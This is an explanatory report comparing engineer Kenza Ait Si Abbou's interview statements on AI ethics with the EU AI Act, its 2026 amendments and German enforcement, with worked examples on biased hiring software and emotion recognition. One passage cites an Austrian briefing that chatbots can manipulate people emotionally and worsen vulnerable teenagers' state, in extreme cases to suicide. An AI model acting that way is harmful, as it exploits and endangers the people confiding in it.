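# Kenza Ait Si Abbou on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and corporate responsibility

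## Who Kenza Ait Si Abbou is and what the EU AI Act requires

Kenza Ait Si Abbou, in full Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini, is an engineer, author and business adviser in Germany who works on artificial intelligence. She grew up in Morocco, spent more than ten years at Deutsche Telekom, held senior posts at IBM and the logistics company FIEGE, and now runs her own advisory firm. In books and interviews she has given her views on what rules AI needs and what companies owe the people their systems affect. The European Union has since legislated on many of the same matters in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which dates from 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act's duties for companies depend on how risky a given use of AI is.

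### Career and books

Ait Si Abbou studied engineering in Spain and Germany, though her biographies differ on the subjects. Rise of AI's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, a conference profile, lists electrical engineering in Spain and business engineering in Berlin. Startupnight's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini* lists telecommunications engineering in Spain, a master's degree in project management in Germany, and then Chinese in China. Her posts at Deutsche Telekom included senior manager for robotics and AI. In 2021 she moved to IBM as director of client engineering for Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

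On 1 September 2023 she joined the executive board of FIEGE, a family business in Greven in north-west Germany, as its sixth member. As chief technology officer, she was in charge of IT, the digital services business and the company's wider use of data. She left the board on 31 May 2025 to work as an independent consultant, and FIEGE (2025) said she would continue to advise the company. In the same announcement, FIEGE credited her with a large part in modernising the technology of the group, which has more than 22,000 staff in 14 countries. It also mentioned new "AI governance structures" without describing them, so she has worked at a large company that drew up internal rules for AI.

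She then founded Scailers. Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, describes it as an advisory firm that helps executive teams develop AI strategies and prepare their organisations for the technology.

Her first book, *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* ("Don't panic, it's only technology"), came out in August 2020 and became a bestseller in Germany. She published *Meine Freundin Roxy*, a children's book about a robot, in 2022. *Menschenversteher* (2023), roughly "one who understands people", is about what she calls emotional AI, meaning machines that recognise, analyse and to some extent imitate human emotions without having any.

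She speaks as an engineer and manager, not as a lawyer. She has worked for companies that sell AI and companies that use it, and is now paid to advise companies on it. She therefore knows first-hand how firms decide to adopt AI systems, but she also has a commercial interest in their doing so, which is relevant to what she says about the burden of rules.

### Providers and deployers

The Act applies to AI systems, which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most of its duties fall on two kinds of actor.

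A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it, gives it away or starts using it under their own name or brand. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a firm builds and sells software that sorts job applications, the firm is the provider, an employer that uses the software is the deployer, and the applicants are neither. *Recital 13*, an explanatory passage of the Act that DATUREX reproduces, states that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. Much of the Act exists for the sake of these people.

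An employer that builds its own sorting tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. A customer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by adapting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The Act covers providers inside and outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

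Ait Si Abbou has experience of both roles. IBM sells AI to other companies, which makes it a provider, while a logistics group like FIEGE is more often a deployer.

### Levels of risk

The Act regulates how AI is used more than the techniques behind it. A language model used to filter spam carries hardly any duties, while the same model used to rank job applicants is part of a high-risk system. The European Commission describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or none. The Act adds no rules for the minimal or no risk level, which covers the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU.

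The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices. They include harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras to build recognition databases. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. They also may not predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. The Act bans systems that sort people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The remaining ban, which relates to the subject of *Menschenversteher*, prevents employers and schools from using AI to recognise emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk.

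An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the sensitive areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses creditworthiness falls under this annex. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift or a medical device is high-risk if the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product.

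A provider may exempt a system that operates in an area listed in Annex III if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, which rules out much hiring software.

The provider has most of the obligations for systems that remain high-risk. It must assess and reduce risks and use data good enough to limit discriminatory results. It must also ensure that the system logs its activity, write technical documentation for the authorities, explain clearly to the deployer how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. In most Annex III areas, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance; only biometric systems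 may need an outside assessor. Compliance therefore depends heavily on how seriously a company takes its own checks.

Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* states that they must use the system according to the provider's instructions. They must also provide human oversight, monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

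Transparency duties apply across these levels. Chatbot users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes. Anyone who legally uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can perform many tasks and that other companies use to build their products. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements, and those whose models could pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, the initial draft did not cover these models, and legislators added them because of the spread of generative AI.

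### The timetable and the changes of July 2026

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU institutions reached political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to a guide by the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The Act was adopted in 2024. Its duties were always meant to start in stages, but the date of the last and heaviest stage has changed. The dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments.

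| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; authorities begin to enforce the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older generative systems |
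| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the digital omnibus, in November 2025. They became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III, which were due on 2 August 2026, by sixteen months, and those for products, due a year later, by twelve. The legislators' reason was that the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. They also wrote that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected, and that the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

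That last assurance is true of the content of the high-risk duties, most of which survive unchanged, but it is harder to accept for the period of the delay. If a hiring system rejects an applicant in December 2026, the applicant can rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, which the Commission considers insufficient for the problems AI brings. The Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight will not yet apply.

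A provider that lawfully places a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could therefore still buy such a system in 2029. Because providers often revise AI software, how much this exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

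The omnibus also changed some of the duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Smaller companies may supply simpler documentation, and medium-sized firms too large for the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise now get some of the same relief. For machinery, the EU will write the AI requirements into its existing machinery law instead of applying the Act's high-risk chapter directly.

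The omnibus also changes the rules on checking for algorithmic bias, a systematic disadvantage for some people in a system's results, which systems often learn from past human decisions. Checking whether hiring software rejects members of an ethnic minority more often than others requires knowing which applicants belong to that minority. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of such sensitive data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The omnibus extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where the check is strictly necessary and no other data, such as anonymised or synthetic data, would do. They must limit access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The new rule allows this wider group, including employers that use purchased systems, to test for bias in this way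 but does not oblige them to.

The omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect by adding the ban on sexual images without consent. The ban covers tools built to make such images, as well as general image generators whose providers have not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. It took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content is 15 million euros or 3%.

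### Enforcement in Germany

The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to set penalties and name the authorities that enforce it. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and Germany missed it by almost a year. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) dates the Bundestag's vote on Germany's implementing law, known as KI-MIG, to 11 June 2026 and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, to 10 July. The law has been in force since 29 July 2026.

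Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the main supervisor. This federal agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, is responsible wherever the law does not name another authority. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in regulated financial business, existing product authorities continue to supervise their products, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts, the law creates a separate chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The chamber takes no outside instructions, although its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents.

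The Bundesnetzagentur is therefore the usual supervisor for companies like those Ait Si Abbou has worked for. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) names the management of workers among the areas it will monitor, and it takes complaints about any breach of the Act, passing them on if another authority is responsible. A worker whose employer uses software to read emotions from faces can complain there now, but a complaint that a hiring system lacks the human oversight the Act requires will have to wait until December 2027.

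### Her interviews on this timeline

Ait Si Abbou gave two of her four main interviews in September and November 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal. She gave the third in May 2021, a few weeks after the proposal, and the fourth in June 2023, six months before the political agreement. All four took place before she joined FIEGE's board. The Act is not named in any of them, and she could not have been judging its final text.

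## Whether AI needs new rules

In November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the Act, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked Ait Si Abbou what people can do when populists and autocrats use AI to abuse their power. Her answer, in Deutsche Welle's *How to use AI properly* (2020), was that "AI is just a tool" and that existing laws already apply to it. Later in the interview she added: "We don't need a new set of digital ethics." Her argument has four steps:

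1. AI is a tool, which people can use for good or for bad.
2. People are responsible for using it properly.
3. The laws and the ethics of the analogue world also apply in the digital one.
4. So nobody needs a separate digital ethics. Companies need to build the ethical judgments people already hold into their products.

Her conclusion concerns only ethics. She gave it when asked whether platforms that profit from their users' emotions must adapt to society's ethics, and she thought they absolutely must. She made a narrower claim about law, that existing laws apply to digital technology. She did not say that those laws are sufficient, and she neither called for nor opposed a new statute.

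A new law can enforce a moral judgment that people already hold. Most people thought it wrong to refuse a woman a loan because of her sex long before banks used software to score borrowers, and a bank breaks the law whether its software or a prejudiced clerk does this. But the woman sees only her own rejection letter. Finding the pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions, and only the bank or its supplier has the records. The Act's logging and documentation duties, which start in December 2027 for credit scoring, will give the authorities records to examine. Someone who agrees with Ait Si Abbou about ethics could accept all of these duties.

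Her claim about existing law remains true now that the Act is in force. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's specialists on Europe, points out that the Act does not regulate AI exhaustively. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply alongside it, although the Commission did not think they were sufficient on their own.

### Who is responsible for a tool

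Calling AI a tool suggests that the outcome depends on the person who uses it. Ait Si Abbou qualified this in the same interview, saying that people believe machines are neutral and then find that the machines discriminate as humans do. A system that has learned a bias can treat people unfairly even if its user means well. FIEGE's AI guidelines, which the company introduced while she was on its board, miss this point. *The focus is on people* calls AI a "neutral tool" whose impact depends on responsible use, although FIEGE also promises in it to recognise and exclude discriminatory algorithms.

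The second premise does not specify which people are responsible. In *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence* (2021), an interview with the literary website poco.lit., which was developing a translation tool, Ait Si Abbou concluded that society is "just as responsible as the development team". Translation programs learn from what people write, so they tend to turn the English word "scientist" into the masculine German *Wissenschaftler*. Self-learning systems also keep learning from their users after release.

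This account of where bias comes from is largely right, but it is less useful to a legislator because courts cannot fine society as a whole. Many systems also learn nothing from an individual user until the provider decides to retrain them, and the provider chooses the data, so it has far more control than any user. The Act accordingly places no duties on private users. Older laws often leave it unclear who in a chain of suppliers and customers has to check an AI system. A new statute can specify who is responsible, which a shared sense of responsibility cannot do.

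### Whether scale changes the argument

Ait Si Abbou accepts that digital technology increases the risks. She told Deutsche Welle that its far greater reach is why the risks are so severe when AI gets into the wrong hands. Six months later, she told poco.lit. that a judge's prejudice is very dangerous for the accused, while the prejudice of another parent at her son's daycare is unpleasant but does less damage, because the judge has more power. She said AI has "a quantitative power" because it "gains power by being used so much".

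Scale alone is a weak argument for new law. Spam filters process enormous numbers of messages, and hardly anyone thinks they need a separate statute. If a familiar wrong happens more often, a government can hire more inspectors and raise the fines under existing laws. The number of users also doesn't determine which uses are high-risk under the Act, so software that scores exams is in the same category whether one school uses it or a thousand.

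The argument becomes stronger when scale changes the kind of harm. A borrower turned down by a prejudiced clerk can try another bank, where the clerk may have different prejudices or none. If all the banks buy the same scoring software, the borrower gets the same answer everywhere. Anti-discrimination law treats each bank's decision separately, and each bank can say it relied on a standard product. Requiring the provider to check its data before selling the software covers all the banks at once. Ait Si Abbou has not made this argument, but it follows from her remark about quantitative power, and it supports new legal duties without requiring new ethics.

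### Platforms and public education

Transferring old judgments works best when a new technology has one clear counterpart in the analogue world, but online platforms have several. Deutsche Welle asked Ait Si Abbou whether large technology companies should be treated like news organisations when they distribute news, or whether they are right to deny responsibility for content they do not produce. She called the question complex and said that IT companies, like all companies, have a social responsibility, which is the same for analogue and digital products.

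That answer includes a duty, but saying that the responsibility is the same does not settle which analogue rule should apply. A newspaper is liable for what it prints, while a postal service is generally not liable for what is in the letters it carries. A platform that ranks and recommends other people's posts partly resembles both. Legislators had to work out a middle course for the internet. Under long-standing EU law, companies that host content can become liable if they know that something is illegal and fail to act.

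She trusted public education to counter political manipulation. She wanted people to learn how fake news, digital bubbles and echo chambers work, to use a variety of media, and to question themselves when everyone around them has the same opinion. This is good advice for readers who come across a false story and can check it, but it helps less against influence that people cannot notice. ÖAW's *Emotionserkennung als Hoffnungsgebiet für KI?* (2024), a briefing from the Austrian Academy of Sciences to the Austrian parliament, describes online marketing that steers customers by analysing emotional states they are unaware of. It also cites a 2014 experiment that Facebook users could not have detected through media training. Adam Kramer and colleagues changed the mix of posts these users saw and slightly altered the mood of what they then wrote.

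The Act bans harmful manipulation and requires deployers to label deepfakes. The labels complement the education Ait Si Abbou asked for, because even an attentive viewer may not recognise a good deepfake without a label, and labels only help people who know what they mean.

### Emotional AI as the hard case

Emotional AI is a harder test of her argument than credit scoring, because it is less obvious which old judgments apply. In *Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, which the German start-up investor High-Tech Gründerfonds (HTGF) published in June 2023, she used the term for machines that read human emotions and partly imitate them.

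She said that people have begun to hold serious conversations with chatbots, sharing secrets and talking about their childhood. She thought they did this because they trust the machine not to tell anyone, and because other people have less and less time for them. The chatbot seems empathetic, she said, but "it's all just a simulation". Her other example was market research, where a computer tests an advertisement by reading participants' emotions from their bodily reactions instead of asking them questions.

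When the interviewer asked whether machines that seem to understand people are good or bad, she replied that it was too early to say. She wanted science to keep pace with the technology and thought social research was particularly necessary. Her answer may still be consistent with her position in 2020, because someone who already has the right ethics can lack the facts needed to judge an intimate chatbot. Whether lonely people who confide in a chatbot end up better or worse off is an empirical question that no ethics, old or new, can answer in advance.

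The evidence is still mixed. In the November 2025 update of its briefing, ÖAW describes therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa, which are meant to offer short-term help with depression or anxiety where therapists are scarce. It also warns that chatbots can manipulate people emotionally and worsen the state of vulnerable teenagers, in extreme cases to the point of suicide. Individual cases do not show how common such harm is, so her call for research still makes sense, but they are a reason not to postpone every safeguard until the research is complete.

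It is doubtful whether the machines used in the advertising tests can do what their makers promise. Ait Si Abbou called it her "bold theory" that machines are starting to understand people, perhaps better than people do, though she also said the technology was right at the beginning. ÖAW is much more sceptical. Developers usually train these systems on material that people have sorted into six basic emotions, such as anger or fear, each with a typical expression. Real expressions vary with the situation and the culture, and nobody can check the labels against what a person truly felt. The systems may also attribute negative emotions to the faces of non-white people in particular. The Commission, too, has serious concerns about the scientific basis. There is a case for rules either way, because the machines will misjudge people if they read emotions badly and intrude on them if they read emotions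 well.

#### Bodily signals

An advertising test with volunteers remains legal, because the Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. The duty to inform people exposed to such systems, in force since August 2026, changes little here, since the volunteers know they are taking part in a test. The duty matters more in shops, where much the same technology could be used on customers who have not volunteered. ÖAW describes plans to film customers' faces, analyse how they react to products and then play advertisements to match.

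According to the publisher's description of *Menschenversteher*, companies already use machines to assess the mood of customers who complain. A call centre that analyses a caller's voice for anger is using a high-risk system and has to tell the caller. The AI Act bans the employer from using the same software to assess the mood of the employee who takes the call, unless it has a medical or safety reason.

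One of Ait Si Abbou's later examples comes close to this line. In *Auch Maschinen brauchen Menschen*, an interview for the transport newspaper DVZ, Kümmerlen (2024) asked her what emotional AI had to do with logistics. She pointed to humanoid robots that Amazon was testing, which can smile and speak, and said early experiments showed that workers accepted them more readily than robots without these abilities. A robot that smiles whenever someone greets it need not infer how that person feels, but one that analyses workers' faces to infer their emotions would normally fall under the ban. Her definition of emotional AI covers both recognising and imitating emotions, while the Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only recognition.

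The exceptions are also imprecise. The Act does not treat pain or fatigue as emotions, so a system may monitor a driver for drowsiness. ÖAW considers the boundary between physical states and emotions unclear, and expects courts to spend years settling what employers may collect.

#### Text-only chatbots

The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or heart rate. Analysing text for emotions remains allowed, even at work. So when people type to the chatbot they confide in, her first example, the ban, the high-risk listing and the duty to inform people about emotion recognition do not apply. If they speak and the system is designed to infer emotions from their voices, the rules apply.

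One reason to draw the line there is that people choose what they write but have little control over their pupils or pulse. The distinction is less convincing for a chatbot that someone has confided in for months, because it may have received far more intimate material than a camera could collect. ÖAW also notes that large language models are making it easier to recognise emotions in text, which is the exempt method.

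Other parts of the Act still cover such chatbots, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine does little for the people Ait Si Abbou described, who already know this and trust it partly for that reason. Their belief that it will not tell anyone is doubtful, because a commercial chatbot's provider usually processes the conversation on its own servers and often stores it. A chatbot company does not take on a psychotherapist's legal duty of secrecy merely because customers confide in its product. These users depend mainly on data protection law to protect what they disclose, so her 2020 point about existing law largely applies here.

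### Her statements on the Act

Ait Si Abbou mentioned the Act in at least two later interviews, both while she was on FIEGE's board, but she did not say in either whether she thought it was a good law. The first was her February 2024 interview with Kümmerlen, when the EU institutions had agreed on the text but not yet adopted it. She said that companies used to write their own guidelines, and that now there was the EU AI Act and an industry standard. She listed five principles to work with: transparency, trustworthiness, robustness, data protection and fairness.

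That is the closest she comes to comparing voluntary rules with legislation, and she describes the change neutrally. Some of her principles are also broader than the Act. She said transparency means that a company labels any application based on AI, whereas the Act requires disclosure only in certain cases. She took data protection to rule out surveillance by facial recognition, while the Act bans only some uses of that technology.

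In mid-2024 FIEGE introduced five AI guidelines, which were based on the Act, according to Transport Journal. Ait Si Abbou said that new technologies bring "risks that we cannot ignore" and that FIEGE would use only applications that meet all five guidelines. The guidelines therefore apply even to low-risk uses, for which the Act requires almost nothing. But they are much less precise than the Act, and FIEGE itself decides whether an application complies.

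The second interview, *Investing In AI Means Investing In the Future*, appeared in January 2025 on the website of the executive search firm Egon Zehnder. Ait Si Abbou explained that FIEGE needed to keep control of its AI projects, partly "because we must comply with the AI Act". This meant keeping an overview of all uses, training the people who work with the tools, observing data protection and ethical requirements, and documenting everything. In practice, a company needs such an overview because it cannot tell which of its systems are high-risk until it knows which systems it uses.

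She also said that making training mandatory can be difficult, especially in Germany. A few weeks later, the Act's AI literacy duty took effect, though the EU has since relaxed it. Her remark describes a practical difficulty in meeting that duty, but she did not present it as a criticism of the Act.

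## What she asks of companies

Ait Si Abbou has been more specific about companies than about legislation. In dotmagazine's *Unconscious Bias and AI* (2020), the German internet industry association eco asked her what guidelines and measures would make AI promote equal opportunities. She replied that developers must deal with ethics and equal opportunity in the design phase, as "part of the minimum requirements", and that companies must check them again in quality assurance. The word "minimum" matters because software teams that are short of time drop optional features first, while a product that fails a minimum requirement should not go on sale.

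She thought this would happen only if companies changed their strategies and values so that short-term profit was no longer their main objective. They also had to act on their social responsibility, and describing it in an annual corporate social responsibility report was "not enough".

In May 2021 she added demands about staff. She explained them in *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht menschliches Bewusstsein* (2021), an interview with the housing industry magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute ahead of her talk at the Aareon Live event. Data scientists already know how to look for bias, she said, but they mostly look for correlations that make no sense. Prejudice is harder to spot, she said, because the people who hold it are unaware of it. She therefore wanted data scientists to train in unconscious bias and learn the different forms of discrimination. She also wanted teams with varied backgrounds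 and skills, in which sociologists are as important as programmers.

### How hiring software reproduces prejudice

Her example for dotmagazine was recruitment. Suppose a company wants software to pick out promising applications. The developers train it on thousands of old applications, treating the recruiters' decisions about whom to invite to interview as examples of good choices. The software looks for features that the invited applicants shared. If the recruiters preferred men, being male predicts an invitation, and so does anything more common among men, such as a career without breaks. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data therefore doesn't remove the preference, and the software applies it to new applicants.

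*Wie diskriminierend ist Künstliche Intelligenz?*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes a case that became public in 2018. A large online retailer's recruitment system reportedly put women at a disadvantage, and the cause was poor training data. CMS adds that software can discriminate even if its data contain equal numbers from each group, for instance because the developers chose discriminatory variables. Ait Si Abbou's advice also goes beyond the data. In Africanshapers' *Math, technology and computer science are feminine* (2021), an English version of her interview with the careers platform herCAREER, she wanted developers to review the whole process, including whether the data are representative, whether the logic is neutral and whether they have tested the software enough.

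She told dotmagazine that machines repeat human prejudices much faster and more widely than a person could. Suppose, as an invented example, that recruiters invite 40% of the men who apply and 30% of equally qualified women, and the software copies them exactly. The gap of 10 percentage points means 10 fewer invitations among 100 women and 10,000 fewer among 100,000. Each woman's chances are the same in both cases, but no single recruiter could read 100,000 applications.

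She also said that the machine would reinforce the bias. Software that only copies the recruiters' invitation rates keeps the gap at 10 percentage points, but ranking applicants by score can widen it. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women send otherwise identical applications, recruiters who invite 40% of the men and 30% of the women would invite 400 men and 300 women. Software that learned these rates would score every man at 40 and every woman at 30. If the employer then invites the 700 applicants with the highest scores, all of them will be men.

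Large numbers of applicants make bias easier to prove. A 10-point gap between 100 men and 100 women could be chance, but the same gap between 100,000 of each could not. An employer can also test the software by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed. This does not work with a recruiter who remembers the first application. Ait Si Abbou told herCAREER that making software robust against bias is not easy, but "certainly easier than getting bias out of people's heads". She is probably right about the differences that an employer thinks to measure.

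### Her demands and the Act's duties

The Act covers much of the same ground for hiring systems, with duties that mostly start in December 2027.

| What she asks for | What the Act requires for hiring systems |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity as a minimum requirement from the design phase | The provider examines its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and acts against them |
| Checks in quality assurance | The provider runs a documented quality management system, with tests before, during and after development |
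| Constant checks after release | The provider and the deployer monitor the system in use |
| Data scientists trained in unconscious bias | Only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| Teams diverse in background and discipline | Nothing binding, though voluntary codes of conduct may include it |
| Short-term profit no longer the primary objective | Nothing |
| More than words in a corporate responsibility report | Technical documentation, registration in an EU database, and fines for breaches |

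Equal opportunity is a broader aim than avoiding unlawful discrimination. Germany's equal treatment law, the AGG, protects people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual identity. Software that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods may not break this law unless it mainly affects a protected group, but it hardly gives everyone an equal opportunity. Her demand is also vaguer. A tester needs to know whether equal opportunity means equal invitation rates for men and women, or equal rates among those who are qualified, and how large a gap counts as a failure. Neither she nor the Act specifies this. The draft of the Act that CMS discussed required training data to be free of errors and complete, but the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

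Once the software is in use, the Act requires much more than she did. The provider must tell the employer how accurate the system is, what its limits are and how to interpret its results. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But a recruiter who reviews the 700 selected applications one by one may find nothing wrong with them, because the bias is visible only in a comparison with the people the software left out. The checks she wanted in quality assurance would reveal it if the testers compare results by group.

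Rejected applicants also gain rights that she did not mention in the dotmagazine and Aareon interviews. CMS explains that the AGG already applies to hiring software, because employers are responsible for the tools they use. But applicants have no general right to learn why an employer turned them down, and CMS considers it practically impossible for them to prove discrimination by opaque software. It criticised the draft Act for giving information to the companies using AI and not to the people affected. The final Act partly corrects this. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and people seriously affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the explanation covers only the applicant's own case, so it may not reveal a gap in how the system treats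 different groups.

The biggest difference from the Act is that companies can ignore her demands without legal penalty. Breaching the Act's duties for high-risk systems can cost a large company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Shortly before the rules on sanctions took effect, Kempe-Müller and Wybitul (2025) warned businesses in *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* that authorities could penalise even minor breaches.

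She asks companies to do more about the make-up of their teams than the Act requires. She argues that people assume everyone else thinks as they do, so a diverse team is more likely to notice a distortion. Diversity is most useful when a team is choosing its tests, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare. A team may test for differences by sex and never think of applicants who use a screen reader or have degrees from abroad. Diversity can't replace the tests, since any team can see the 10-point gap in a table of results, but even a diverse team will miss it without testing. There is also a practical reason to leave team composition to voluntary codes, as a start-up with three founders can hardly represent every group its product will affect.

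Her demand about profit is even harder to turn into law. An authority can inspect test results, but it cannot easily tell which goal a company puts first. Fines make it less profitable to neglect the tests, whatever the company's values are.

### Users' share of the responsibility

These demands put the burden on companies. But in the same month as the Aareon interview, Ait Si Abbou told poco.lit. that society shares the responsibility equally, because systems keep learning from users. Whether a system keeps learning this way depends on how its provider runs it.

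A video platform that adjusts its recommendations after every click learns from users all the time, and her remark that people have to think about the consequences of every like fits this case well. Other models learn from users only when the provider retrains them, and many do not learn from use at all. The provider fixes their parameters after training, so scoring one application has no effect on how such a model scores the next. Society influences these models through the texts and decisions in their training data. A chatbot with fixed parameters may store a user's earlier messages and refer to them later, but this does not change the model for anybody else.

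She told herCAREER that hiring software can become biased again even after developers have made it non-discriminatory, because people screen the new candidates and the machine learns from their choices. Those people are the employer's recruiters. Applicants have no influence on what the system learns, and the general public has very little. She cites such learning as a reason for sharing responsibility with society, but in this case it takes place inside a company, which could stop it by no longer feeding the recruiters' choices back into the system.

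Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased results influence later ones. Deployers must make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Her claim risks giving companies an excuse. A provider whose software rejects women could reply that it merely reflects society, and that society should change first. If everybody is responsible, a rejected applicant has nobody in particular to complain to. The excuse is especially weak where the company has a simple remedy. A translation provider, for example, can show both the masculine and the feminine German word for "scientist", even though it cannot change how most Germans speak.

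Ait Si Abbou told poco.lit. that people make technologies, "so people have to take responsibility for them", and she called for more critical reflection in development teams. In her interview with herCAREER, she concluded that because systems keep learning, developers can never consider the problem of bias solved and must keep testing for it after release. On this reading, the public's influence on a system gives the company more to do. Society has to unlearn its prejudices over many years, and meanwhile the company has to test its product. Both can be fully responsible for their own tasks, just as a car maker must fit working brakes even if some drivers are careless.

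This reply supports shared responsibility but not her claim that it is shared equally, because users seldom know whether a system is learning from them and cannot withdraw the product.

### Competition and early release

In June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had become popular, she told HTGF that generative AI was in her view "not yet mature enough for widespread application". She saw a risk of careless use. Under fierce competition, companies sometimes use the technology too soon, and problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy violations become clear only afterwards. Too strong a focus on profit speeds this up.

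Ait Si Abbou encouraged start-ups to use AI to work more efficiently and develop new products. She accepted that young companies must concentrate completely on their business at first, but said they also had to be aware of AI's power and "act responsibly". These two pieces of advice conflict when a bias test would delay a launch, and she didn't say which should prevail. Her 2020 answer implies that the test should come first, because a product that fails a minimum requirement is not ready.

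Start-ups probably would not follow that rule voluntarily under the competition she describes. Imagine, again with invented numbers, two start-ups competing for 10 million euros in sales of hiring software. Testing for bias costs 1 million and delays the launch. If only one start-up tests, the other launches first and wins 7 million of the sales. A start-up that skips the tests later loses 2 million through repairs and lost customers.

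| | The other start-up tests | The other start-up skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing earns** | 4 million | 2 million |
| **Skipping the tests earns** | 5 million | 3 million |

Each start-up earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. But if both skip them, each earns 3 million instead of the 4 million it would have earned if both had tested. So even founders who want to be careful have a reason to rush. The table leaves out the applicants, who bear much of the harm and are not the start-ups' customers.

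Companies can keep holding back untested software if customers will pay for tested products. An employer is liable under the AGG for discriminatory software, so it has a reason to ask the provider for test results. If enough employers asked, a start-up that launched untested software would no longer win most of the sales. But rejected applicants can rarely prove discrimination, as CMS explains, so employers have less reason to ask. Large buyers with their own AI guidelines, such as FIEGE, could still insist on tests, but this would help only with the products they buy.

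A binding rule can solve the start-ups' problem by making both test, if breaking it costs more than the 1 million that each gains by skipping the tests. A fine alone might not be enough. For small companies, including start-ups, the Act caps fines at the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with an annual turnover of 7 million euros would pay at most 210,000 euros for breaching its high-risk duties. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw its system from the market, which is a stronger threat because the company would lose the sales as well.

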